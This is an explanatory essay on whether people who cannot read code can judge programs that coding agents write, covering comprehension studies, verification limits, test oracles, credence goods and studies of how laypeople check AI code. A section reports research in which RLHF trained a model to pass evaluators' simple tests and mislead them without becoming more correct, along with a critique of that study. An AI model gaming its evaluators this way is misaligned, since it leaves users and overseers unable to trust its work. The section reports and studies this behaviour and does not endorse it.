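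The result of Daniotti et al. seems to conflict with the later finding by Demirer and colleagues that supervised agents helped the least active developers most. This is probably partly because the tools differed. The data in the first study end in 2024, before coding agents were common, when a person usually had to fit the AI's suggestions into a program and fix whatever broke. Experience helps with that work, and agents now do much of it. Even early-career developers can already program, so neither study measures how AI affects people who start with no programming skill.

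The consultants in Boston Consulting Group's trial were closer to that position, and they gained a lot. But their task was well defined, and someone else marked their answers. The newcomers on GitHub had to decide for themselves whether the AI's code was good enough to keep.

### Understanding the program afterwards

Most programs need changes after they are finished, and then it matters how well somebody understands them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

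The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Then everyone answered questions about their own code. Some questions showed students two pieces of code that did the same thing and asked which one was in their program. The chatbot group was right 96 percent of the time and the agent group 59 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. On questions about what a piece of their code was for, the chatbot group scored 86 percent and the agent group 63 percent. Both groups scored about 75 percent on questions about how the website would change if someone altered a given line. Balepur and colleagues think these last questions may have been too easy, or that agent users may still have understood how the website behaved without knowing the code.

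Among students who used the agent, weaker programmers handed in games as good as those of stronger programmers but understood their games less well. With the chatbot, stronger students built better games. With the agent, therefore, teachers and employers could no longer rely on a good program as a sign that its maker understood it.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features, and this time everyone had only the chatbot. The agent group had no significant advantage. A statistical model of the results suggests that two effects offset each other. Starting with a better program raised the agent group's scores by about 18 points, but understanding it less lowered them by about 20. These estimates are rough because there were only 54 students, and the link between understanding and later success is only a correlation.

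The students who said they understood their code less did score lower, and those who used the agent still preferred it. In a survey for *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 61 percent of 33 students believed they could instruct an agent to get the result they wanted, but only 36 percent believed they could tell whether its code was correct.

This experiment applies only partly to people who can't program. The chatbot group understood their code because they had written it. The Romanian teacher couldn't have written hers, so she lost no understanding by using AI, and she gained an application. Taking the agent away is also a somewhat artificial test for people who expect to use one for every later change. Being able to work without it matters if the service is down, the work is too confidential to share, or the agent can't fix a fault. Otherwise, the owner may not need to understand the program at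 all.

### Where a program's theory lives

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave an answer to this question long before coding agents existed. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls their theory of the program, and that the code is secondary. He takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

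A programmer with the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how a new demand fits into what already exists. Naur thinks nobody can write all of this down, because it depends on recognising when one situation is relevantly like another. He believes rules can't capture that kind of likeness, just as they can't capture the likeness between two faces.

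His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and a second group was to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code, extensive documentation and the original group's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have destroyed the simplicity and power of the design. The original programmers saw this at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without their guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

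Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. By this standard, many vibe-coded programs were never alive, because nobody has held their whole theory. A domain expert holds part of it, since she knows what the program is for and can often say what it should do in a new case. But she can't connect that knowledge to the code, and the agent that wrote the code doesn't remember writing it in the next session.

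*Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, a program's theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code. People and machines can inspect and run the theory there, which they can't do with an idea in a programmer's head. Unlike Naur's second group, agents can also reread large amounts of code every time they make a change. In Replit's benchmark, the best model completed a long series of feature requests with a fully working product more often than not. Naur's argument would not lead one to expect this from agents that retain nothing between sessions, though the products were new and did not have ten years of changes behind them.

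But an agent can't settle every question by reading the code. The code of the school-trips application would show an agent that the application accepts a trip in the year 1, but not whether somebody wanted this or never thought about it. Only a person who knows about school trips can say that it is wrong. An owner can write such decisions down for the agent. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, a woman with no formal training in software used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice that she could not have built alone, with scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. At the start of every session, the agent reread lists of unfinished work and a rulebook of lessons from earlier in the project.

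Her rulebook contains some of the knowledge Naur thought only people could hold, and it helped her keep a complicated system going for months, but it could contain only what she or the agents had noticed. She could try a new page in a private copy of the system and judge whether it did what she wanted. But she could not see for herself whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. She had to rely on reports from other software that her agents had also written, and those reports were sometimes wrong.

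Naur recommended throwing away a dead program's code and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than trying to recover the old theory. Coding agents make this advice much quicker to follow. The teacher could have a new school-trips application in another seven minutes. But nobody could assume that it handled dates, duplicate pupils or column headings the way the old one did, so most of the 24 hours of testing would have to be repeated.

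## Is checking a program easier than writing it?

Testing the school-trips application took far longer than building it, even by hand. Many people would expect the opposite, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. If this holds for software, somebody who can't program could have an AI write the program and reject whatever doesn't work.

Suppose the receptionist at a small clinic is tired of taking bookings by phone, so she asks a coding agent for an appointment-booking app. Patients log in and choose a free slot. They can open a page for each of their appointments, which shows the reason they gave for the visit. The receptionist tries booking a slot, which then shows as taken, and a confirmation email arrives. She can't read the code, but she has to decide whether to send the link to 5,000 patients.

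### Why checking looks easy

A sudoku player fills a grid so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. This can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes only 27 quick looks, one for each row, column and box. Similarly, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some patience, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. The gap grows with larger numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of multiplying two prime numbers of 1,000 digits each. Recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second. Cook thinks an unreliable AI can be acceptable when its solutions are this much easier to verify than to generate.

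Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems, NP and P. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. If the question is whether a sudoku has a solution, the certificate is a filled grid. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it quickly without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that for some problems finding an answer is harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

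Some of the receptionist's work is like this. Suppose the app also proposes a weekly rota for four doctors who share three rooms and have all asked for different days off. She might need an evening to work one out herself, but she can check the app's rota in a few minutes by going down the list of requests, without needing to know how the app made it.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) applied the idea to software and to the training of AI. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though "any layperson" can quickly check that it works properly. If he is right, the receptionist is in a good position. But he also lists tasks where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing code takes as much work as writing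 it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. Wei adds that preparing a good set of test cases lets anyone check a new program quickly without reading it.

His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many solutions, and the training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. This works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when the check is fast, can run on many solutions at once, closely tracks their quality and can rank them. A browser test of whether a slot fills does well on most of these points. It is much harder to score whether a patient could ever find a way to read somebody else's record. If Wei's law holds, coding agents should improve faster at what the receptionist can see than at what she can't. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*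 (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a similar gap in research on AI agents up to August 2026. The evidence that systems can act in more ways is stronger than the evidence that anybody can independently verify the results.

### Programs that stop

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the intuition comes from a biased selection of problems, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For some other problems, checking is harder than finding a solution. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, such as one line that prints "hello". But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

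The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If a checker could always tell whether a program halts or runs forever, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the result is "halts", the program loops forever, and if the result is "runs forever", it stops. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

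Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the impossibility of deciding whether every program halts extends to other properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

The same reasoning shows that no tool can determine, for every booking app, whether it will ever put two patients in one slot. If such a tool existed, we could use it to find out whether any given program halts. We would build a booking app that runs the program in the background, handles bookings correctly until the program finishes, and then double-books every slot. This app double-books if and only if the program halts, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which Turing's argument rules out.

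The theorem is weaker evidence against the receptionist than it may seem, because it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and rules out only a single method that works on every program. People verify particular programs all the time. For example, a program without loops or other repetition obviously halts. A buyer can also refuse any program she can't follow and ask for a simpler one, as professional reviewers do with tangled code. But all code is equally obscure to the receptionist, so she wouldn't know which parts to send back.

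Cook's prime number example, in reverse, gives a more practical reason for doubt. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the product has exactly two prime factors. A stranger given only the product has no practical way to confirm this, but could do so quickly if given the two primes as well. Similarly, a programmer who has written a rule against double bookings knows why they can't happen and can show the rule to a colleague, but the receptionist gets the app without any evidence she can use. A formal proof, in which a computer checks that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, is the most complete evidence of this kind, but somebody has to produce it and understand what it covers.

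In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that he and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, have such different expectations about AI because Christiano considers verifying solutions generally easy. If it were, people could hand over almost any work and reject what came back wrong. But checking can be easier than writing and still be too hard for the person who has to do it. A hospital system might take a team five years to write and one year to check, and a receptionist still couldn't do that year of checking. AI has also changed the comparison, because when an agent can write an app in minutes, an afternoon of checking takes up most of the total time.

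### One booking and every booking

The two sides are mostly talking about different claims. Checking a filled sudoku means checking one grid against 27 conditions, and checking that "this patient's booking went through" also involves only one case. "The app handles bookings correctly" is a claim about every patient, every slot and every order in which people might press the buttons. Even if only the date of birth and the slot varied, 100 years of birthdays and 2,000 slots would give about 73 million combinations. Trying one per second, day and night, would take more than two years, and that excludes names, free text and what other patients are doing at the same time.

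The receptionist can confirm that the proposed rota respects everybody's days off, but to confirm a claim that it is the best possible rota, she would have to know that no other arrangement is better.

Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the claim. A single input that triggers a fault is enough to show that the app has one, just as one filled grid shows that a sudoku has a solution. Jan Leike, also an alignment researcher, relies on this in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He expects people to struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by an AI, because it may contain many subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it. This can help even people who can't program, as long as they can reproduce the fault on the screen.

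Confirming many faults doesn't show that none are left. In principle, a computer that can recognise a fault could try every possible input and would eventually reach one that triggers a fault, if such an input exists. If none exists, the search might never end, and at no point would the lack of a result prove that the app was correct. Likewise, if the receptionist tries everything she can think of and finds no more faults, she still hasn't shown that the app is correct.

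### What the receptionist can see

She notices whether a slot fills when a patient books it, whether it then disappears from the list, and whether the app offers appointments on a Sunday, when the clinic is closed. She will probably also notice if the reminder email names the wrong doctor. Wei's layperson does well at these checks, and for many small tools they may be the only ones that matter.

Other faults depend on timing. Suppose two patients want 10:00 on Tuesday. When the first presses the button, the app checks whether the slot is free and then saves the booking, which takes perhaps a twentieth of a second. If the second patient presses the button during that time, the app still finds the slot free and saves another booking, and both patients get a confirmation. The receptionist can't produce this fault while testing alone with one mouse.

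Patients might not trigger it often either. If two of them each press the button at a random moment within the same hour, the chance that they press within a twentieth of a second of each other is about 1 in 36,000. But if both are waiting for the clinic to release next week's slots at 8:00 and press within the first ten seconds, the chance is about 1 in 100. A programmer reading the code would look for a database rule that refuses a second booking for the same slot, and could find out in a minute or two whether it is there.

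The clock change causes a different problem. Say the clinic is in Britain, where clocks are one hour ahead of universal time in summer and match it in winter. Programs often store times in universal time and convert them for display. Suppose this app always converts using today's difference, even for appointments on other dates. In September, a patient books 10:00 on 3 November. The app stores this as 9:00 universal time and displays 10:00. After the clocks go back on the last Sunday of October, the app displays the appointment as 9:00. Every trial booking the receptionist made in September would have looked right.

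The most serious of these faults involves access control. Each appointment page has a web address that ends in a number, such as 1041. The app requires visitors to log in, but doesn't check whether they are allowed to see the appointment they ask for. A patient who changes 1041 to 1042 can therefore read why somebody else is seeing the doctor. The receptionist is allowed to see every appointment, so nothing looks wrong from her account.

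### When nobody knows the right answer

To judge a test, somebody has to know what the result should have been. Testers call the source of this knowledge a test oracle. For a single booking, the receptionist is the oracle, because she knows that the slot should fill. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle, or if it has one in theory but determining the right output would be too difficult in practice.

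This is most obvious when people write a program to get an answer they don't have. For example, an app might calculate the order of appointments that gives patients the shortest total wait. If the receptionist already knew the answer, she wouldn't need the app. Weyuker also included programs with too much output to check. The receptionist could compare every line of a yearly report on 10,000 appointments with the diary, but she won't. The person testing may also misunderstand the rule. If a doctor asks for "bimonthly" check-ups, meaning every two months, and the receptionist thinks he means twice a month, her test will pass when the app schedules them twice a month.

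Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as useful tools that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A tester using one can get a miss, where a program that did something wrong appears to pass, or a false alarm, where a program that behaved properly appears to fail.

A false alarm can do damage when a coding agent acts on it. Suppose a better version of the app reserves a slot for two minutes while a patient fills in the form. The receptionist sees the slot on a list that hasn't refreshed yet, tries to book it and gets an error. She reports this as a bug, and the agent removes the reservation step. This stops the error but also removes the protection against double bookings. A programmer would probably have asked why the step was there before removing it.

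A partial oracle is often enough to find faults. A schedule that puts a doctor in two rooms at once is wrong, even if nobody knows what the best schedule is, and a total of 230 appointments must be wrong if the daily figures add up to 240. The receptionist knows many such rules because she knows the clinic. These rules catch impossible results but miss ones that are wrong but possible, such as an appointment moved from 10:00 to 9:00 when both slots were free.

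### Fifty clean bookings

Suppose the receptionist makes 50 trial bookings, picked at random from the kinds of booking that patients will make, and all 50 go well. If the app fails in a fraction *p* of bookings, the chance of 50 successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)^50.

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.058, so with 95 percent confidence she can rule out only failure rates above roughly 6 percent. (The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.) If patients make 40 bookings a day, a failure rate just under the limit would mean about two failed bookings every day.

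She will almost certainly miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 booking in 10,000, the chance that she misses it in 50 trials is 0.9999^50, or 99.5 percent. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, she would need about 30,000 trials. At one a minute, eight hours a day, that would take about three months of working days.

How much this matters depends on what the fault does and how many people use the program. At 40 bookings a day, this fault would occur at the clinic about once a year. If it causes a double booking, the receptionist can apologise and find another slot, so three months of testing to prevent it would not be worthwhile. If a thousand clinics used the same app, it would happen about four times a day. A small tool for one workplace therefore needs much less evidence that it works than a product with many customers.

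A computer can also run the trials, perhaps 30,000 bookings in an hour, as long as somebody has given it a rule for recognising a bad result. A coding agent can write such tests itself, but if it also wrote the program, the rule and the program may share the same mistake.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the receptionist's own trials probably don't. She is likely to book under her own name, for tomorrow, one appointment at a time. She might learn little more from fifty such trials than from five, and she would never find the problem with simultaneous bookings this way.

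Deliberately chosen tests can also work far better than random ones. A tester who has seen the clock-change fault before would set the test computer's date to November, look at an appointment booked in September and find the fault within minutes, without needing anywhere near 30,000 trials. Testers can therefore get past the limits of random testing, but they need to know what tends to go wrong.

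Attackers choose their inputs deliberately too, and a single unsafe page is enough for them, so the receptionist needs every page to be safe. Patients hardly ever edit the address of a web page, so the appointment pages almost never fail in ordinary use, and a million random bookings would not expose the fault. Somebody who wanted the records might try changing the number in the address within the first few minutes. If that worked, they could write a short script to collect every page.

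### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists software provision among the prime examples, along with car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

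Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. Often they mean a good whose buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether their problem has gone. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes such customers, who can judge after a repair whether it was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. Other economists mean a good whose buyers know exactly what they want but can't find out whether they got it. For example, buyers who want tuna caught without harming dolphins can't tell it from other tuna by taste.

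Dulleck and colleagues use the term in the first way, but the second fits the booking app better. The receptionist knows that patients shouldn't read each other's records, but she can't tell from using the app whether they can. The app's other properties fall into all three categories.

| Property of the app | When the receptionist can judge it | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear layout and correct opening hours | Before she sends patients the link | Search |
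| Bookings saved and reminders sent | In the first days of use | Experience |
| Right times after the clock change | At the end of October | Experience |
| No double bookings | If two patients arrive for the same slot | Experience, at best |
| Backups that can restore the data | On the day she needs one | Experience |
| Patients see only their own records | Possibly never | Credence |

The categories depend partly on who is buying. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary, and so may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Chiu and Karni cite an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took significantly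 longer detours with passengers who knew less about the best route.

Showing buyers what they have received may not help much if they don't know what they needed. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in an experiment in which 936 participants traded as sellers and customers. Sellers knew whether each customer needed high or low quality when they chose what to provide, but the customers didn't. In some groups, sellers had to charge for the quality they provided, so customers knew what they had received but not whether it was what they needed. This had at best a minor effect on how well the market worked, while requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality had a large effect.

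If the agent gives the receptionist the full source code, she is a little like those customers, because she still can't tell whether a necessary check is missing. One difference is that the sellers in the experiment could make money by providing too little, whereas the missing check in the booking app is more likely an oversight. But a mechanic who skips a repair at least knows about it, and if nobody has read her program, she may have nobody to ask.

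A professional security tester would easily find the access fault in this app before any patient used it. The tester would create two made-up patients, log in as one and try to open the other's appointment. The receptionist could do the same in five minutes without reading any code, but she would first have to learn that it is worth trying. She would then have to repeat the test for every page that shows patient data, and again whenever the agent changes the app.

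## How do people who cannot read code judge what the AI gives them?

The receptionist could find the access fault in five minutes if she knew to look for it. Some researchers have asked people like her how they check AI-written programs, and others have given them work with known faults and counted how many they caught. What people say about their checking is more reassuring than the number of faults they catch.

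### What people say they do

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. The non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. The novices had done tutorials, courses or small projects, and the professionals wrote, maintained or reviewed code as part of a job or research. Everyone rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the median rating for some of them.

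| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can build software I couldn't have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| AI code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error I ask the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

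The three groups agreed that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and their answers did not differ by more than chance could explain on any of the six statements about quality. Non-developers therefore don't seem to be naive about AI-written software in general. But the statements were also general, and someone can agree that AI code hides deeper problems without being able to name or find one.

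When the code had problems, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging (tracing a fault to its cause in the code). They were also more likely than either other group to give up on code they couldn't understand. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Fawzy and colleagues describe a "perception–action gap" in which most people know that the code may be bad, but their ability to do something about it depends on experience.

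Running the program to see what happens was equally common in all three groups, so professionals rely on this check too, though they might differ in what else they do. The differences between the groups were modest. Group membership accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers about asking again and 7 percent in answers about giving up.

Group no longer had an effect once the researchers added three measures of practice to their model: how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how many hours they coded in other ways. Each step up the scale for hours of other coding was associated with 15 percent higher odds of checking more often and 15 percent lower odds of asking the AI again instead of debugging. None of the measures clearly explained why people gave up.

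Programming experience still matters, and much of the difference between the groups is in hours of ordinary coding. Some 46 percent of the non-developers never coded without vibe coding, while roughly half of the professionals spent at least 11 hours a week coding without it. In the model, practice seems to count for more than the label of developer, which is mildly encouraging because a non-developer can get some practice. But the model can't show that practice causes people to check, since careful people may be more inclined to learn to code.

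All of this is self-reported, so it leaves out any faults that people failed to notice. People also chose their own labels, and of the 96 whom the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire, 25 had put themselves in a different group four weeks before. A professional who reports always checking may mean reading every changed line, while a non-developer may mean clicking through every screen.

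### What people catch

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI model wrote and ran code for eight analyses of a television company's sales. The researchers gave participants a plain-language account of the methods and results, corrected wherever it didn't match the code, and asked them to list the shortcomings.

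To make participants suspicious, the researchers highlighted a warning in every task that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. They also had participants first restate the method in their own words, and gave the three best a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

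Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without accounting for holidays, and most of these marketing people missed that. Nobody objected when the AI looked for ways to maximise sales only within what the company had done in the past, which ruled out options such as spending more on advertising than ever before.

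This complicates the idea that a domain expert can make up for not reading code. The accountant in the Claude Code study could check a script because she knew what the month-end figures should be. The marketing people had no such figures, because the analysis was supposed to tell them something new. They had to apply what they knew to an unfamiliar method, and Virk and Liu think this was where they struggled. They still identified 79 flaws between them, nearly three quarters of which involved technical content.

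Ten people is a very small sample, and the model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain. In ordinary work, they also aren't paid to look for them.

People who can read code also miss many problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a coding agent and six small tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the rest, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

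Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. The success rate was 17 percent for beginners, 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who knew no Python would presumably have done worse than the beginners, except on faults they could expose by trying the right input.

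*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 students at a one-day hackathon in Brazil. They built software in nine teams, four of which mixed computing students with others. Twenty-seven students answered a survey, but only four of them came from outside computing, so the results are limited evidence about non-experts. Nineteen of the 27 said their application was mostly or completely functional. Twenty-two reported a small or moderate number of bugs, two reported severe ones and three reported none. Nobody tested the applications independently, so those three may have had no bugs or may have missed them.

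The event does show what a programmer adds to a team. Teams made up only of computing students treated the AI's code as a starting point and fixed bugs by hand. One of them sorted its problems into those a prompt could solve and those that needed manual work. A team with no programmer can't fix the problems that need manual work. Gama and colleagues also cite a study in which less experienced students relied more on prompting, while advanced students reviewed and changed the code more often. This fits what people told Fawzy and colleagues.

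### Confidence, with and without AI

Concern about misplaced confidence goes back to spreadsheets. A spreadsheet formula is a small program, and its writer tends to check it by looking at the number it produces. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), a review by Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, describes an experiment in which 86 percent of the students made an error in their spreadsheet. It also cites laboratory studies, audits and surveys in which people were highly confident in spreadsheets that contained quite a few errors.

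Panko then tried to reduce the overconfidence, with modest success, in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008). According to *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), he showed participants evidence that all spreadsheet developers were overconfident, and their accuracy improved slightly. People who audited their own work corrected 92 to 96 percent of the errors they found, according to the same paper, so errors were evidently easy to correct once found.

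AI now writes some spreadsheet formulas, but people still check them by looking at the result. GridBook, a spreadsheet tool that turns a plain-language request into a formula, let users see the request, the formula and the result. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues report in a section reposted as *Beyond The Final Answer* (2025) that users mostly judged the formula by "eyeballing" the result. People who check only the result may be as confident as those who write a formula by hand, but they have less reason to be, because someone who writes a formula at least knows what they meant each part to do.

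The best-known evidence that AI makes this worse comes from a study of security, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In it, 47 people, mostly students, were given five programming tasks with security risks. Thirty-three had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 had no AI. On a task about encrypting text, 21 percent of those with AI wrote a secure solution, compared with 43 percent of those without. On a task about signing a message, so that the recipient can tell who sent it, the figures were 3 and 21 percent. Yet on every task, people with AI rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

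These results are less solid than they look. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points. Results on the fifth task were mixed, and when Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the effect of AI fell just short of statistical significance.

Later studies disagree on whether AI makes code less secure, but they find overconfidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers did one security task with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, and another without it. Copilot made it much easier to get a working program, raising the success rate on the harder task from 45 to 91 percent. But none of the solutions was fully secure, with or without AI.

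After the tasks with Copilot, only three of the 44 developers said their solution was insecure, compared with eight after the tasks without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So these professionals were too confident in both cases, and Copilot may not have been the cause. But Copilot did help more of them produce a working program, whose security they could then misjudge. The consultants who used ChatGPT are better evidence that AI itself can raise confidence, because they came to expect too much of it after a few hours.

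*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, reports that when engineers use AI, they shift from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it while reviewing code. Someone who can't review code may not think about security at all.

### Training an AI on the checks that people make

A person's checks may also affect what the AI learns to produce. Many developers train models on human approval: people judge a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever they approved. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether a model trained this way would get better at the task or only at winning approval. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

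In a pilot study, people judging a program wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for it. To imitate this checking, the researchers trained a small model by rewarding it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

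The trained model's programs were hardly more often correct than the untrained model's, but the students approved them more often. They accepted 29.6 percent of the untrained model's wrong programs and 47.9 percent of the trained model's, although they spent slightly longer on each of the trained model's programs. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27 percent of the full tests for the problem, while the untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so students had to rely more on the tests that the model had in effect learned to pass.

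In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original evidence, mostly in a separate experiment on questions about stories. The software had cut the stories so short that in at least 86 percent of cases the model couldn't have known the answer. When they fixed this and used a newer model, accuracy rose to 72 percent and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

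The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have pushed the model towards dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of either experiment, so their work does not overturn the measured rise from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. But that rise may well exaggerate what happens in normal training.

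They don't dispute the underlying concern, and Wen and colleagues' own results offer some support for it. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness instead of the two easy tests, it misled people far less often. A company can therefore reduce the problem by training on thorough tests. For users, this means a program may pass the obvious checks because somebody trained the AI to pass them.

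### Three ways for a check to fail

People who accept a faulty program may have gone wrong in quite different ways, and a survey can't easily tell them apart.

Some people don't check. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment hardly looked at the agent's work as long as nothing seemed broken. This can be sensible when little is at stake. Several interviewees deliberately skipped checks in such cases, and few people would criticise Blashki for not auditing his to-do list. But one interviewee also admitted that when busy, they might not notice that they had stopped paying attention.

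Others test the program but check the wrong thing. A participant in the study by Perry and colleagues got code for signing messages from the AI, used an error message to work out what was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the program when it passed them. The program was still insecure, because the tests checked whether it produced a signature and not whether an attacker could forge one. This person looks diligent and would truthfully tell a survey that they test AI-written code. The receptionist who made fifty trial bookings made the same kind of mistake.

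Other people look in the right place but can't interpret what they see. In one of Virk and Liu's tasks, the AI chose between two methods of predicting sales and reported that the better one had a mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales) of about 134 million. That figure should have prompted somebody to ask whether the predictions were any good. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiency and thought that comparing two methods was productive. A real estate manager wrongly objected that there should be more data for testing the model than for building it, when the usual practice is the reverse.

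Dissanayake and colleagues also found all three problems among programmers who missed hidden faults: some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the fault, and some had the evidence but misread it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault survived, the participant was confident or very confident that the code met every requirement.

### What training and explanations could mend

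Getting people to check is probably the easiest part. In the same experiment, the share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent after they saw how their first three solutions had done. Some of this may have been practice. The effect of seeing a failure also seemed to fade quickly. When a hidden fault came in the next task, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, but when a task with correct code came in between, only in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single warning when someone starts building software won't do much. Virk and Liu's participants had a warning on every task, and it couldn't show them what to look for.

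People need training to know what to look for, though perhaps not much. Somebody could give the receptionist a short list of tests, including the one with two made-up patients. The list would cover many common faults, but not those specific to her clinic.

It can also help to ask the AI about security. Only two of the 44 developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues deliberately raised it with Copilot. When the researchers later added one sentence asking Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of an unsafe or unspecified version of the encryption protocol. But it fixed only 42 percent of another common fault, and never mentioned three of the faults in the harder task. Someone who can't read the code couldn't tell whether Copilot had fixed a fault or missed it.

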